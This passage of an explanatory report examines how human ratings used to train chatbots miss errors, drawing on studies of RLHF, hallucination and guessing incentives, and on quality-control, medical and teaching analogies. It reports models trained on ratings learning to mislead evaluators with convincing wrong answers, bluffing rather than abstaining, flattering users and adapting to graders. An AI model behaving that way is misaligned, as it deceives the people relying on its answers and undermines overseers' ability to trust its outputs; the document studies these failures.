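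### How much did the set-up matter?

*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* reports two serious problems in the code for the question-answering runs. During training, the program cut each story to about its first 480 tokens, a tenth of the average length. GPT-4o judged that 86 to 88 per cent of the questions were unanswerable from what remained. The reward models received only the question, the two options and the argument, without the story, so they could reward an argument for sounding good but had almost no way to reward the right choice. When Chandna, Fluri and Carroll repeated the training, the resulting model chose the same letter for about 98 per cent of questions.

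They then gave the full story to both the language model and the reward model built from Chatbot Arena votes. They also switched to a newer language model and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent during training. When they kept the newer model but went back to the shortened stories, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose, so the newer model or the added reasoning had also made some difference.

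According to Chandna and colleagues, the original team replied that the missing information was part of the design, because real evaluators also work with limited information. The 2024 paper does not mention it. The critics accept that training on human feedback can reward a system for misleading people, but they doubt that these results show how often this happens in ordinary training.

The criticism doesn't invalidate the measurements of the human evaluators, who had the passage and still approved more wrong answers after training. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human evaluation, so nobody knows how convincing the remaining 28 per cent of wrong answers were in their corrected version. They also did not test the other reward model, and they looked only briefly at the programs, where the training code had cut off about 30 per cent of the problem descriptions.

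In these two studies, training made answers more accurate when the reward model had the story, so that the reward depended partly on the truth, and more persuasive when it did not. A rater who has three minutes to judge a long legal answer, or who knows nothing about drug doses, is somewhere between these cases.

### Arguments that shift people's judgement

An argument can change how people rate an answer even when they already know the subject. *Arguments that Alter Minds* (Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues, 2025) used 100 multiple-choice questions that need only common sense. One question was where a person without a car might listen to talk radio in private, and the right answer was the bedroom. GPT-4o wrote one argument for and one against the right answer to each question, and did the same for one wrong answer. The arguments contained no new evidence. For example, the argument against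 the bedroom was that people often share one.

People rated how plausible each answer was, from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely), after reading one or both of the arguments. The table shows how the average rating differed from that in an earlier study in which people saw no argument. The first figure in each cell is for questions about social situations and the second is for general common sense.

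| Argument shown | Right answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| In favour | −0.26, −0.44 | +0.47, +0.45 |
| Against | −1.39, −1.08 | −0.49, −0.45 |
| Both | −0.75, −0.65 | +0.05, −0.17 |

On the social questions, these shifts were large enough that wrong answers with an argument in their favour were rated slightly higher on average (2.81) than right answers with an argument against them (2.72). Even an argument in favour of a right answer lowered its rating. The researchers suggest that arguing for something obvious makes people suspect it is open to doubt.

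When right and wrong answers both came with supporting arguments, the right ones still scored about a point higher. A rater comparing the two would therefore probably choose correctly, and ratings could correct the error. But a chatbot user usually gets one answer with one argument for it, and has to supply any objection from memory.

### Facts the model never learned

Sometimes people can easily see that an answer is wrong, but the model cannot produce a better one. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Tauman Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn.

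Marking one of these birthdays wrong rules out one of 365 possible dates. If the model tried dates in random order, it would need 183 ratings on average to reach the right one, and those ratings would not help with anyone else's birthday.

Kalai and colleagues prove that models make such errors after their initial training on text, even if the text contains no mistakes. Their argument links writing true statements to recognising them. Imagine a pile of statements about birthdays, half of them true and half of them random false ones. A language model can sort the pile by accepting every statement to which it assigns more than a certain probability. If it rarely produced false statements, it would also sort well. Where nobody could sort well, the model must therefore produce many false statements:

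error rate ≥ 2 × share of statements sorted wrongly − two correction terms

Birthdays follow no pattern, so for people whose birthdays never appeared in the training text, sorting the statements is no better than tossing a coin, and half of them are sorted wrongly. If the correction terms are small, the formula then gives an error rate close to 100 per cent.

One correction term is the number of valid answers divided by the number of invalid ones, which is only 1/364 for a birthday. The other measures how badly the model is calibrated. A forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 70 per cent of the days for which they predict a 70 per cent chance of rain. The proof needs only a much weaker version of this property, which initial training tends to produce. A model that answered "I don't know" to everything would avoid errors, but it would match its training text very poorly.

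Kalai and colleagues estimate how many facts are missing from the training text using a method that goes back to Alan Turing. The share of facts that appear exactly once in a sample is a good estimate of the chance that the next fact will be new. If 20 per cent of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the model should get at least about 20 per cent of birthdays wrong. Almost every country's capital appears many times, and models rarely get capitals wrong.

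These results describe a model before anyone has rated its answers. Ratings can then correct some false statements, and Kalai and colleagues cite evidence that training on human feedback has reduced common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. In such cases the training text contains both the myth and the correction, so ratings can reinforce the right answer. When there is no right answer to reinforce, as with an obscure birthday, ratings can only teach the model to say that it doesn't know, as they did over nine rounds in the study of extractive question answering.

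Some errors come from how a model is built. When asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in each of ten trials, and other chatbots gave answers as high as 7. A person can easily see that the answer is 1, but these models read text in pieces that usually contain several letters, which makes counting letters hard. Ratings might teach a model the answer for this word without teaching it to count letters.

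### Failures too rare to appear in a sample

Suppose a chatbot gives a dangerous answer once in 10,000 times, and developers have people rate 5,000 answers picked at random. The chance that the sample contains no dangerous answer is

(1 − 1/10,000)^5,000 = 0.61

| Answers rated | Dangerous answers expected | Chance that the sample contains none |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 90% |
| 5,000 | 0.5 | 61% |
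| 10,000 | 1 | 37% |
| 30,000 | 3 | 5% |
| 50,000 | 5 | 0.7% |

If the chatbot answers a million questions a day and 1 answer in 10,000 is dangerous, it gives about 100 dangerous answers a day. Raters who carefully check 5,000 answers will more often than not find no dangerous ones. Finding none in a sample of that size is good evidence only that the true rate is below about 6 in 10,000.

The raters also have to notice the failure. At the false approval rate of 70.2 per cent that Wen and colleagues measured, people would catch only about three dangerous answers in ten. The chance that nobody rejects a dangerous answer in a sample of 5,000 answers then rises from 61 to 86 per cent. If raters also wrongly reject 1 per cent of good answers, the developers receive about 50 mistaken rejections and probably at most one or two correct ones.

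Rare failures also tend to cluster. A chatbot might give sound advice about medicines in general but the wrong dose for children with kidney disease. If the sample contains no questions about such children, the ratings provide no information about those answers, however many other answers people rate.

Common faults are much easier to find. In Meta's experiment with heart ratings, 2 to 3 per cent of the tuned chatbots' answers contained the word "bye". A random sample of 5,000 answers would include at least 100 such answers, enough to show that many were out of place and to train a reward model to score those lower.

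### Effects that appear after the rating

People usually rate an answer within seconds or minutes, before they know what it has led to. A user can press thumbs down at once if a chatbot writes a program that crashes the first time it runs, but if the program works until 29 February and then deletes a customer's records, the user may have given it a thumbs up years earlier.

An experiment at Microsoft Research shows how an early rating can differ from later results. In *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work*, Kewenig, Tankelevitch and colleagues (2026) had 297 people write two workplace documents with the help of a language model: a proposal about a four-day week for city employees and a plan for hybrid working. For the first document they wrote, about half of the participants used a version that, before drafting anything, asked who would read the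 document and what it should achieve, then offered ways to divide up the task. Everyone wrote the second document with the ordinary version.

| Measure | Guided group | Ordinary group |
|---|---|---|
| Time on first document | 27.8 minutes | 16.4 minutes |
| Mental load during first document (1 to 10) | 4.71 | 3.96 |
| Remembered first topic three days later | 64.6% | 45.6% |
| Remembered second topic three days later | 54.4% | 38.0% |

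The guided group wrote better documents. On a scale from 1 to 4, a language model scored their first documents 0.09 points higher and their second ones 0.07 points higher, so a little of the benefit lasted after the questions had gone. People who rated a fifth of the documents saw a larger difference, of more than 0.4 points each time. They saw the original formatting, however, and the guided documents had more headings. The language model scored plain text.

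Yet the guided group rated the AI 0.34 points less helpful on a five-point scale and felt less in control. Training the system on these ratings would teach it to stop asking questions.

The evidence about memory is weak, because only 159 people answered the follow-up survey and the size of the effect is very uncertain. The low ratings may also have been reasonable, since the questions added 11 minutes to a 16-minute task for a modest gain in quality, and a busy person might well prefer the faster version. People rated the experience of writing accurately enough, but they did so before they could know how well their documents would compare or what they would remember.

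A system with low ratings does not always have benefits that the ratings do not capture. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, tested versions of GPT-5.4-mini that differed only in their standing instructions. One version was told to put accuracy before agreement. When a simulated user repeatedly argued for a wrong answer, this version was right 81.9 per cent of the time, compared with 59.6 per cent for the version without special instructions. About 400 people then discussed policy questions with one of the versions or used it to improve their emails. They rated the accuracy-first version as less respectful and less satisfying than the others, and less trustworthy than the version without special instructions. However, the final emails of people who used the accuracy-first version were not detectably better.

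The participants discussed matters of opinion, such as a ban on single-use plastics, or complained about a wrong pair of headphones. They rarely had reason to insist on a false fact, so they experienced the chatbot's disagreement without its main benefit. They would benefit in a later conversation, when they were mistaken about a medicine or a deadline and the chatbot kept disagreeing.

### When guessing pays

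A model that lacks a fact can guess or abstain, and the scoring decides which is better. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs k points. If the model has a chance p of being right, guessing earns on average

p − k × (1 − p)

This is more than 0 when p is greater than k/(1 + k).

| Cost of a wrong answer | Guess only if the chance of being right exceeds |
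|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 3 | 75% |
| 9 | 90% |

The first row is ordinary right-or-wrong marking, in which a wrong answer scores the same as "I don't know". Guessing is therefore always the better strategy. Even a guess at someone's birthday, with a 1 in 365 chance of being right, scores higher on average than "I don't know".

Human ratings add a further complication, because people approve some wrong answers. A wrong answer that gets past the rater earns 1 point, and only the others cost k. If raters approve every right answer, the threshold becomes

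1 − 1 / ((1 + k) × (1 − false approval rate))

With a penalty of 3, the threshold for guessing falls from 75 per cent when raters catch every error to 50 per cent when they miss half of them. If raters approve at least 75 per cent of wrong answers, guessing is again always worthwhile. With the false approval rates that Wen and colleagues found, the threshold would be 53 per cent before training on Chatbot Arena votes and 16 per cent afterwards. Developers may intend a heavy penalty for wrong answers, but training can still reward bluffing if raters can't spot the errors.

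Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) illustrate the problem by comparing two OpenAI models in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, o4-mini answered almost everything and was wrong more than three-quarters of the time. GPT-5-mini often abstained and made far fewer errors, yet o4-mini scored slightly higher on accuracy. Only one of the ten popular tests the researchers reviewed gave any credit for admitting uncertainty.

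They also tried a simple safeguard on four leading models of late 2025. Each model answered a question twice and abstained if its two answers disagreed. The published scores imply these results for GPT-5:

| GPT-5 on SimpleQA | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 49% | 44% | 7% |
| Abstains if two answers disagree | 42% | 14% | 44% |

The safeguard removed about two-thirds of the wrong answers, but a developer who looked only at accuracy would see a 7-point drop. Accuracy fell for the other three models too.

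When the researchers stated the scoring rule in the question, the models abstained more often as the penalty for a wrong answer rose, but not often enough. When that penalty was equivalent to 3 or 9 points, all four models scored below zero without the safeguard. They were overconfident, since answering "I don't know" to every question would have scored higher.

SimpleQA compares answers with known facts, so these results do not come from human ratings. But raters can create the same incentive. In the experiment by Hosking and colleagues, crowdworkers lowered the overall score far more for a refusal than for a factual error. A model trained on such scores would learn to answer when it should abstain.

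Ratings can also discourage guessing if people can judge whether the system was right to abstain. Users of Gao and colleagues' extractive system could judge this because they had the paragraph in front of them. Someone who asks a chatbot for an obscure date and is told "I don't know" can't tell whether it could have given the correct date.

### How often models guess in practice

Artificial Analysis, an independent AI testing firm, measures guessing with AA-Omniscience, a set of factual questions. The firm takes the questions a model failed to answer correctly and calculates how often the model gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining. The website Live in the Future lists the results for three leading models of spring 2026 and their scores on the Intelligence Index, a measure of overall ability.

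| Model | Intelligence Index | How often it guessed when it lacked the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 60 | 86% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 57 | 36% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 57 | 50% |

These percentages are shares of the questions that a model did not answer correctly. GPT-5.5 answered 57 per cent of all questions correctly, so its rate of 86 per cent means that it gave about 37 wrong answers and abstained about 6 times per 100 questions. A model that abstained on every question would have a rate of zero but would be useless.

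The figures show that models with similar overall scores can differ widely in how often they guess. They don't show how much of the guessing comes from human ratings, because each company also uses automatic checks and other training methods, and the models ran at different effort settings. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* argues that some questions will always be unanswerable, but that a model can avoid making up answers to them by abstaining.

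## Are these effects specific to AI?

Many of the problems described so far also occur outside AI. Manufacturers were checking samples of their products long before anyone rated a chatbot, hospitals ask patients to rate their doctors, and universities ask students to rate their teachers. In these settings too, scores vary by chance, samples miss rare faults, and people learn to do well on a measure without doing better work. The main difference is that training automatically changes a chatbot to suit its raters, whereas inspecting a manufactured part does not change it.

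### Telling trouble from chance

In the 1920s, engineers at Bell Telephone Laboratories wanted to know when a rise in faulty parts meant something had gone wrong. Shewhart (1931) sets out their method in *Economic Control of Quality of Manufactured Product*. He begins by asking the reader to write the letter "a" several times, identically. Nobody can, because the pencil, the paper and the writer's surroundings all vary slightly. Shewhart calls unknown influences like these chance causes. An assignable cause is one that engineers can find and remove, such as a worn tool.

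A process is "controlled", in Shewhart's sense, if people can use past experience to predict, within limits, how it will vary. A controlled process can still produce faulty parts, but at a predictable rate.

A control chart shows whether a process has stayed within those limits. For the share of faulty items, engineers usually draw the limits at

average share ± 3 × √(average share × (1 − average share) / number inspected)

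If only chance is at work, a result rarely falls outside them. Engineers therefore look for an assignable cause when one does, and otherwise leave the process alone. Shewhart gives a year of monthly results for two kinds of telephone apparatus, and the formula gives these upper limits for an average month:

| Apparatus | Inspected per month | Average share faulty | Upper limit | Worst month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
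| Type A | 483 | 1.1% | 2.5% | 3.0% (15 of 498) |
| Type B | 149 | 1.0% | 3.3% | 3.0% (3 of 99) |

The worst month was equally bad for both types, but it indicated a problem only for type A. With about 100 items, three faulty ones could easily be due to chance.

Shewhart insisted that no theorem could justify such limits, and that they had to prove useful in practice. Bell's engineers applied the limits to about thirty telephone parts, removing assignable causes as they found them. Between 1923–24 and 1926, the average share of faulty parts fell from 1.4 to 0.8 per cent. There was no comparison group, so other improvements may have helped. In another test, the engineers measured the electrical resistance of a new insulating material 204 times. Some results fell outside the limits, and the engineers found and removed several causes. After that, every result fell inside the limits, and considerable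 further work found no other causes to remove.

The same arithmetic applies to ratings. If 60 per cent of users usually approve a chatbot's answers and the developers collect 200 ratings a week, the control limits are about 50 and 70 per cent. A fall to 55 per cent is within them, so it is no reason to change anything. But a control chart shows only whether the ratings have changed, not whether they are right. If most users wrongly believe that a passport takes six weeks, approval of that answer will stay high and steady.

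### Correcting too often

The statistician W. Edwards Deming adopted Shewhart's distinction but called the two kinds of cause common and special. His funnel experiment shows what happens when people treat common causes as special ones. Someone drops a marble through a funnel onto a target, and it lands a little off-centre each time. They can leave the funnel alone or move it after every drop.

Reshef, in *The Funnel Experiment*, reproduces Deming's figures for 15 drops under four rules. The random error in each drop is the same under every rule, so only the adjustments differ. Averaging the squares of the distances from the target gives these results:

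| What the person does after each drop | Average squared distance |
|---|---|
| Leaves the funnel over the target | 7.6 |
| Moves it from where it is, by the size of the miss, in the opposite direction | 20.7 |
| Moves it to the opposite side of the target, as far away as the marble landed | 84.7 |
| Moves it to where the marble landed | 17.8 |

Moving the funnel to cancel each miss doubles the variance in the long run. If the funnel was over the target and the marble landed 3 centimetres to the left by chance, the move leaves the funnel 3 centimetres too far to the right. The next miss is then the new random error minus the old one, and the variances of two independent errors add up. Chance made the increase larger in Deming's 15 drops.

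Under the last rule, each marble lands at the previous landing place plus a new error, so the tenth landing contains ten errors and has ten times the variance of a single drop. Minitab's *Demonstration of the Deming funnel experiment* explains that the results eventually drift away without limit. Results under the third rule also move away without limit, swinging from one side of the target to the other.

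The Deming Institute lists changing an organisation's policy after the latest employee satisfaction survey as an everyday example of this mistake. Rewriting a chatbot's instructions after every dip in approval would be another. Training each version from the previous one rather than from the original model carries a risk similar to that of the last rule, because accidental changes from one round stay in the model unless later ratings happen to correct them.

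Macgregor (1990), in *A Different View of the Funnel Experiment*, objects that the experiment rarely resembles continuous production, where engineers have adjusted processes successfully for decades. The funnel's errors are independent, so the last miss doesn't help predict the next one, but it does help in the many real processes that drift. For example, if passport waiting times have risen from six weeks to ten, the chatbot's answer needs to change.

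Small corrections offer a compromise. If the person cancels only a fraction f of each miss, the variance of a stable process rises by a factor of 2/(2 − f), so correcting a fifth of each miss adds only 11 per cent. If someone knocks the funnel 10 centimetres off target, the same rule brings it back to within about 1 centimetre after ten drops. Training in small steps on many ratings has a similar advantage over reacting fully to each complaint.

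### Checking a sample

A buyer who receives 10,000 bolts can't measure them all. In acceptance sampling, which Harold Dodge helped develop, the buyer inspects a random sample and uses the result to decide whether to accept or return the whole delivery. For example, the buyer might inspect 50 bolts and accept the delivery if no more than one is faulty.

| Share of bolts that are faulty | Chance that the buyer accepts the delivery |
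|---|---|
| 1% | 91% |
| 2% | 74% |
| 5% | 28% |
| 10% | 3% |

The rule reliably stops very bad deliveries, but it often accepts mediocre ones and returns some good ones. A larger sample distinguishes good deliveries from poor ones more accurately, but it costs more. Chatbot developers face the same trade-off when they decide how many answers to rate before releasing a new version.

These figures are correct only if the inspector recognises every faulty bolt in the sample. If the inspector misses 40 per cent of the faults, the chance of accepting a delivery with 5 per cent faulty bolts doubles from 28 to 56 per cent.

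### How much do inspectors miss?

Inspectors of manufactured goods have an error rate of about 1 in 1,000 on the simplest tasks but 20 to 30 per cent on most others, according to *The Role of Visual Inspection in the 21st Century* by See, Drury and colleagues. They miss faults much more often than they reject good items. Searching is harder than deciding, so an inspector who would recognise a crack may never look at the right spot. Inspectors also miss faults when they have too little time, and report faults that aren't there when they have too much.

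Inspectors sometimes err towards rejection. In *Visual Inspection Reliability for Precision Manufactured Parts*, See describes an experiment for the US nuclear weapons programme in which 82 inspectors looked for eight kinds of defect in 140 parts. They rejected 85 per cent of the defective parts, slightly above the industry average of 80 per cent, but also 35 per cent of the good ones. At those rates, if a tenth of parts were defective, about four in five rejected parts would be good. Reinspecting parts based on inspectors' confidence did not effectively improve accuracy.

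Choosing better inspectors is difficult. One of See's co-authors, Ann Speed, studied more than 1,000 airport security officers who examine X-ray images of bags. Her team gave them tests, including ones of eyesight and general intelligence, but no test or group of tests explained more than 4 per cent of the variation in their accuracy. Even experienced radiologists missed about 30 per cent of positive cases in a 1959 study, according to a review from the NRC, the US nuclear regulator.

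High error rates among judges are not specific to AI. An inspector who finds 80 per cent of faults has a false approval rate of 20 per cent, in the terms used for chatbots. The people who judged question answering for Wen and colleagues had much higher rates, though checking an argument about a long story is very different from looking for a scratch.

### Inspection or a better process

Suppose a factory makes 1,000 items, of which 200 are faulty. Its inspectors catch 60 per cent of the faulty items and wrongly reject 5 per cent of the good ones. They therefore reject 120 faulty items and 40 good ones. Of the 840 items that pass, 80, or 9.5 per cent, are faulty.

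The factory could add a second inspection or reduce the number of faulty items it makes.

| What the factory does | Faulty items that pass | Good items that pass | Share of passed items that are faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspects once | 80 | 760 | 9.5% |
| Inspects twice, with independent mistakes | 32 | 722 | 4.2% |
| Inspects twice, with inspectors who miss the same faults | 80 | 722 | 10.0% |
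| Halves the faults in production and inspects once | 40 | 855 | 4.5% |

A second inspection helps only if the inspectors miss different faults. If they miss the same ones, the second inspection removes more good items but no more faulty ones, so the customer receives a slightly worse batch. Halving the faults in production works almost as well as an independent second inspection and leaves the factory with 133 more good items to sell.

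This reasoning underlies the third of the Deming Institute's *14 Points for Management*, which tells companies to "cease dependence on inspection to achieve quality" and build quality into the product instead. Deming still wanted companies to measure, but to use the measurements to find out what to change and who could change it.

*Some Statistical Logic in the Management of Quality* (Deming, 1971) describes 20 workers who did the same job and together produced 2 per cent defective items. The differences between them were no larger than chance would produce. Criticising the workers with the most defects would not have helped, because they had no control over the materials, the machines or the lighting. Only the managers could reduce the 2 per cent, by changing the conditions that all 20 shared. Deming thought managers usually made the mistake of ending quality control once they had removed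 the special causes, meaning those specific to a particular worker or machine.

Chatbots have common causes of error too. A person's birthday may be missing from a model's training data, or the model may answer every question about passport renewals from the same outdated page. Marking individual answers wrong removes neither cause. Several similar complaints can still lead a developer to the outdated page, so ratings can help diagnose errors even where training on them would achieve little.

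### Do satisfied patients get better care?

A chatbot user's thumbs up is more like a patient's rating of a doctor than an inspector's check of a bolt. The inspector can measure the bolt against a drawing, but patients have no such standard for their treatment, although they can judge whether the doctor listened to them.

Fenton, Jerant and colleagues (2012), in *The Cost of Satisfaction*, followed 51,946 American adults who had rated their doctors in a national survey. The patients answered four questions about communication, such as whether doctors explained things clearly, and gave an overall score for their care. In the following year, the most satisfied quarter of patients spent 8.8 per cent more on health care than the least satisfied quarter and had 12 per cent higher odds of a hospital admission, after adjustment for age, income, insurance, health and earlier use of care.

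The most satisfied quarter of patients also had a 26 per cent higher risk of death, with a margin of error from 5 to 53 per cent. The researchers tracked deaths among 36,428 of the patients, of whom 1,396 died over an average of about four years.

Fenton and colleagues suggest that patients like doctors who agree to their requests, including requests for unnecessary drugs and tests that carry risks. They cite evidence that doctors whose pay depends more on patient satisfaction are more likely to order unnecessary services, such as advanced scans for recent back pain. If they are right, ratings encourage doctors to agree to patients' requests, much as they can teach a chatbot to agree with its users.

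The study did not randomly assign patients to satisfying or unsatisfying doctors. Seriously ill people may rate their doctors more highly because they depend on them more. But the most satisfied patients reported better health at the start, and the difference in deaths grew to 44 per cent when the researchers left out the sickest patients. Illness that the survey didn't measure could still explain some of the difference.

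A reanalysis of the same survey, *Methodological Considerations When Studying the Association between Patient‐Reported Care Experiences and Mortality*, weakens the case further. It separates deaths that medical care can prevent from those it can't. Satisfaction was associated with deaths that care could not have prevented, but not significantly with preventable ones. If doctors were pleasing patients at the expense of good treatment, one would expect the opposite pattern. More than half of the patients also moved to a different quarter of the satisfaction scale within a year, so a single rating is a poor guide to a patient's care over several years.

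Other research points the other way. *Examining the Role of Patient Experience Surveys in Measuring Health Care Quality* (Anhang Price, Elliott and colleagues, 2014) reviewed the literature and found that better patient experiences generally go with better clinical results, safer hospitals and patients who follow medical advice more closely. The evidence as a whole does not show that pleasing patients raises their risk of death. Patients' ratings seem informative about communication, which matters for health, but they can't show whether a particular scan was necessary.

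### Do students learn more from teachers they like?

Studies of teaching can avoid the bias that arises when students choose their teachers. At the United States Air Force Academy, the registrar randomly assigns students to teachers for compulsory courses. Everyone in a course follows the same syllabus and takes the same exam, and mathematics teachers divide the marking by question. Carrell and West (2010), in *Does Professor Quality Matter?*, used records of 10,534 students to compare teachers of introductory calculus.

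The researchers measured each teacher's effect on exam results in that course and on the same students' results in later courses that rely on calculus. They then ranked the teachers on both measures and on their student evaluations.

| Rankings compared | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Student evaluations and results in the same course | +0.36 |
| Student evaluations and results in later courses | −0.31 |
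| Results in the same course and in later courses | −0.68 |

Students gave higher ratings to teachers who helped them do well in the current exam, but those teachers' students tended to do worse afterwards. The teacher who ranked last for later results came sixth in the evaluations. Carrell and West suggest that less experienced teachers, who had seen the exam in advance, may have taught mostly what it tested, while more experienced ones taught for deeper understanding.

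A teacher one standard deviation better than average raised results by only about a twentieth of a standard deviation, in both the current course and later ones. The negative link between these two effects is also less certain than −0.68 suggests. Carrell and West's main statistical model implies a correlation of about −0.15, which could be due to chance. The negative link between evaluations and later results is better supported. It appeared on all six evaluation questions they report, though it was statistically significant on only three.

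*Do the Best Teachers Get the Best Ratings?* (2016) reviews studies of this kind and finds the same reversal. Highly rated teachers contribute most to results at the end of a course, while teachers with relatively low ratings seem to contribute most to later results. But Insler, McQuoid and colleagues (2021) found in *Fear and Loathing in the Classroom* that teachers of first-year courses who raised scores on a common final exam also raised their students' later results. Their students were also randomly assigned, and the study covered a wider range of subjects. Teaching that helps with an exam therefore doesn't necessarily harm later learning. This result concerns exam scores rather than student evaluations, so it doesn't show whether students can recognise the most useful teachers.

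Like the users of the guided writing tool, students rate a course before they know how useful its lessons will be later.

### Paying for what can be measured

In his 1975 article *On the Folly of Rewarding A, While Hoping for B*, the management scholar Steven Kerr collected cases in which organisations reward something other than what they want. For example, universities hope for good teaching but promote people for research. Kerr also observed that doctors face more blame for missing an illness than for treating a healthy person, which encourages them to treat too much. People in these cases are responding to the rewards they are offered, and need not be stupid or dishonest.

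The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom turned this idea into a mathematical theory in 1991. In their model, a worker divides effort between several tasks, and the employer can measure some of them better than others. Suppose a teacher has ten hours a week to divide between exam practice and explaining why the methods work, and finds both equally tiring. If the school pays a bonus for each exam point and nothing for deeper understanding, the teacher earns the most by spending all ten hours on exam practice, whether the bonus is £5 or £1. If the school values understanding but can't measure it, it may do better to pay a fixed salary and rely on the teacher's willingness to do both.

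A more precise measure can make results worse. A school with a noisy exam might offer only a small bonus for scores, or none, but with a precise exam it might base pay on scores and neglect everything else.

Developers can apply the same advice by limiting how much they train on ratings, as DeepSeek did with R1. A chatbot's behaviour changes more gradually than the teacher's in the example, because the drift penalty rises more steeply with each further change. Lowering the pressure in training weakens a habit that raters favour, whereas cutting the teacher's bonus from £5 to £1 doesn't change the teacher's behaviour.

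### A product that adapts to its judges

Rejecting a faulty bolt in a factory has no effect on the next one until somebody works out what caused the fault. Training, by contrast, uses each rating to change the model's parameters without anyone establishing why the answer failed.

Skipping the diagnosis matters most when wrong answers can look better than right ones. Suppose 60 per cent of a chatbot's answers are right, 20 per cent are wrong but convincing, and 20 per cent are obviously wrong. If an inspector discards only the obvious mistakes, 75 per cent of the remaining answers are right and 25 per cent are wrong but convincing. Now suppose the developers instead train the chatbot at a pressure of 2, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for an obvious mistake.

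| Method | Right | Convincing but wrong | Obviously wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ratings | 60% | 20% | 20% |
| Discarding the obvious mistakes | 75% | 25% | 0% |
| Training, with convincing mistakes rewarded like right answers | 73% | 24% | 3% |
| Training, with convincing mistakes rewarded 0.5 more | 51% | 46% | 2% |

If raters merely fail to notice the convincing mistakes, training does about as well as inspection. If they prefer those mistakes to right answers, perhaps because the mistakes sound more confident or agree with the user, training makes them more than twice as common, and further rounds would increase them again. The bolt inspector doesn't have this problem, because a faulty bolt that passes inspection doesn't lead the factory to make more like it.

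People can also learn to mislead when they are rewarded for persuading others. A car salesman paid on commission may discover that customers buy more cars after hearing an exaggerated figure for fuel economy, and repeat the figure to everyone. He learns what persuades customers from his sales, just as a question-answering system learns what persuades raters from their ratings. But the salesman may know that the figure is false and hold back out of honesty or fear of the law. Training on ratings has no such check unless the developers add another reward or the raters detect the falsehood.

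Training also gives a model far more practice than a person gets. OpenAI's summarising model wrote about a million summaries while learning from its reward model. A salesman who met ten customers a day, 250 days a year, would need 400 years to make a million pitches.

Manufactured products can also be built to cheat tests. Volkswagen admitted in 2015 that it had fitted diesel cars with software that detected emissions tests and reduced pollution during them. Engineers designed that software to cheat, whereas Højmark and colleagues' experiments with o3 suggest that reinforcement learning can make a model more responsive to its grader without anyone intending it. This seems to be the strongest reason to treat AI differently, though salespeople and exam coaches also adapt to their judges without anyone telling them to mislead.

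### Corrections with side effects

Training a model on one answer can change its other answers. Razin and colleagues, for example, tried to train a model to refuse more unsafe requests, and it refused fewer. Adjusting a machine can have side effects too. A baker who raises the oven temperature to cook the middle of a loaf may burn the crust. But the baker knows roughly what heat affects and can check the whole loaf. Listing everything that a change in a language model's parameters might affect is much harder, and there are far too many possible questions to check them all.

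Unpredictable side effects are not unique to AI, because people also carry lessons from one case to another. A doctor who has been sued for missing a rare disease may start ordering extra tests for patients with different symptoms. But a colleague can explain which patients need the test, and a passport clerk can understand that "ten weeks" applies only to ordinary renewals. A thumbs down doesn't include those limits, so the system has to learn them from other examples, and developers have fewer ways to anticipate side effects.

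### One fault for every user

Suppose 1,000 people each ask a different clerk how long it takes to get a passport, and each clerk has an independent 5 per cent chance of being wrong. About 50 people will get a wrong answer, and any of them who asks a second clerk will probably discover the mistake. Now suppose they all ask the same chatbot, which is also wrong on 5 per cent of questions but always gives the same answer to a given question. Either all 1,000 will be misled or none will. The average error rate is the same, but asking the chatbot again won't reveal a mistake.

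The contrast is less extreme in practice, because chatbots vary their answers and clerks may all have read the same outdated leaflet. Factories also have single points of failure. Deming (1971) describes a worker who used a stencil to print the figures on instrument dials made by 100 other people. Her mistakes were costly because she printed the figures after the instruments had been calibrated. She was skilled and careful, yet her defect rate was stable, and Deming concluded that she could not lower it without "a complete brain-wash" and a fresh start.

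A chatbot's developers can restore an earlier version, as OpenAI did when it withdrew the sycophantic ChatGPT update, and every user gets the repair. A manager cannot do this with an employee. Developers can also keep an old version for comparison, as Gao and colleagues did in their nine-round study, whereas a school cannot compare a teacher with an exact copy from before a training course. Giving everyone the same model therefore makes its mistakes more widespread, but also easier to study and reverse.

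### What counts as a good answer?

People want different things from an answer about grief or an explanation of calculus, so there is no specification for a good one like the diameter and tolerance specified for a bolt.

This problem is common to most services. Deming's 1971 lecture applies quality control to hospitals, libraries and airlines as well as factories, and leaves the consumer to judge what is right or wrong with a finished product. Organisations can still set standards for part of the work. An airline can measure late departures and lost bags, but these figures don't show whether passengers felt well treated.

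Answers to questions also have both measurable and unmeasurable qualities. Raters may reasonably disagree about whether an answer on passport renewals should mention the fee. But the passport office publishes the waiting time, so developers can check whether the answer gets it right, as a factory checks a bolt. Users who give the answer a thumbs up usually haven't checked.

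## How can ratings be made to catch more?

After a model was trained on Chatbot Arena votes, Wen and colleagues' evaluators approved 70 per cent of its wrong answers. To catch more of these errors, developers can give raters more help with checking or have a program do some of the judging.

### Quotations that raters can check

A rater who sees only an answer has to know the subject or look it up. *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) describes GopherCite, a DeepMind system that sends the question to Google Search, reads the pages it finds, and writes an answer followed by a quotation from one of them. The program restricts the model to copying from the page when it writes the quotation, so the model cannot invent the words.

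Raters judged whether each answer was a plausible reply and whether the quotation was enough to show that the whole answer was true. They approved 80 per cent of answers on both counts for a set of factual search questions, and 67 per cent for requests for explanations. These figures rose to 90 and 80 per cent when the system declined to answer the questions with the lowest predicted ratings, about a third of the total.

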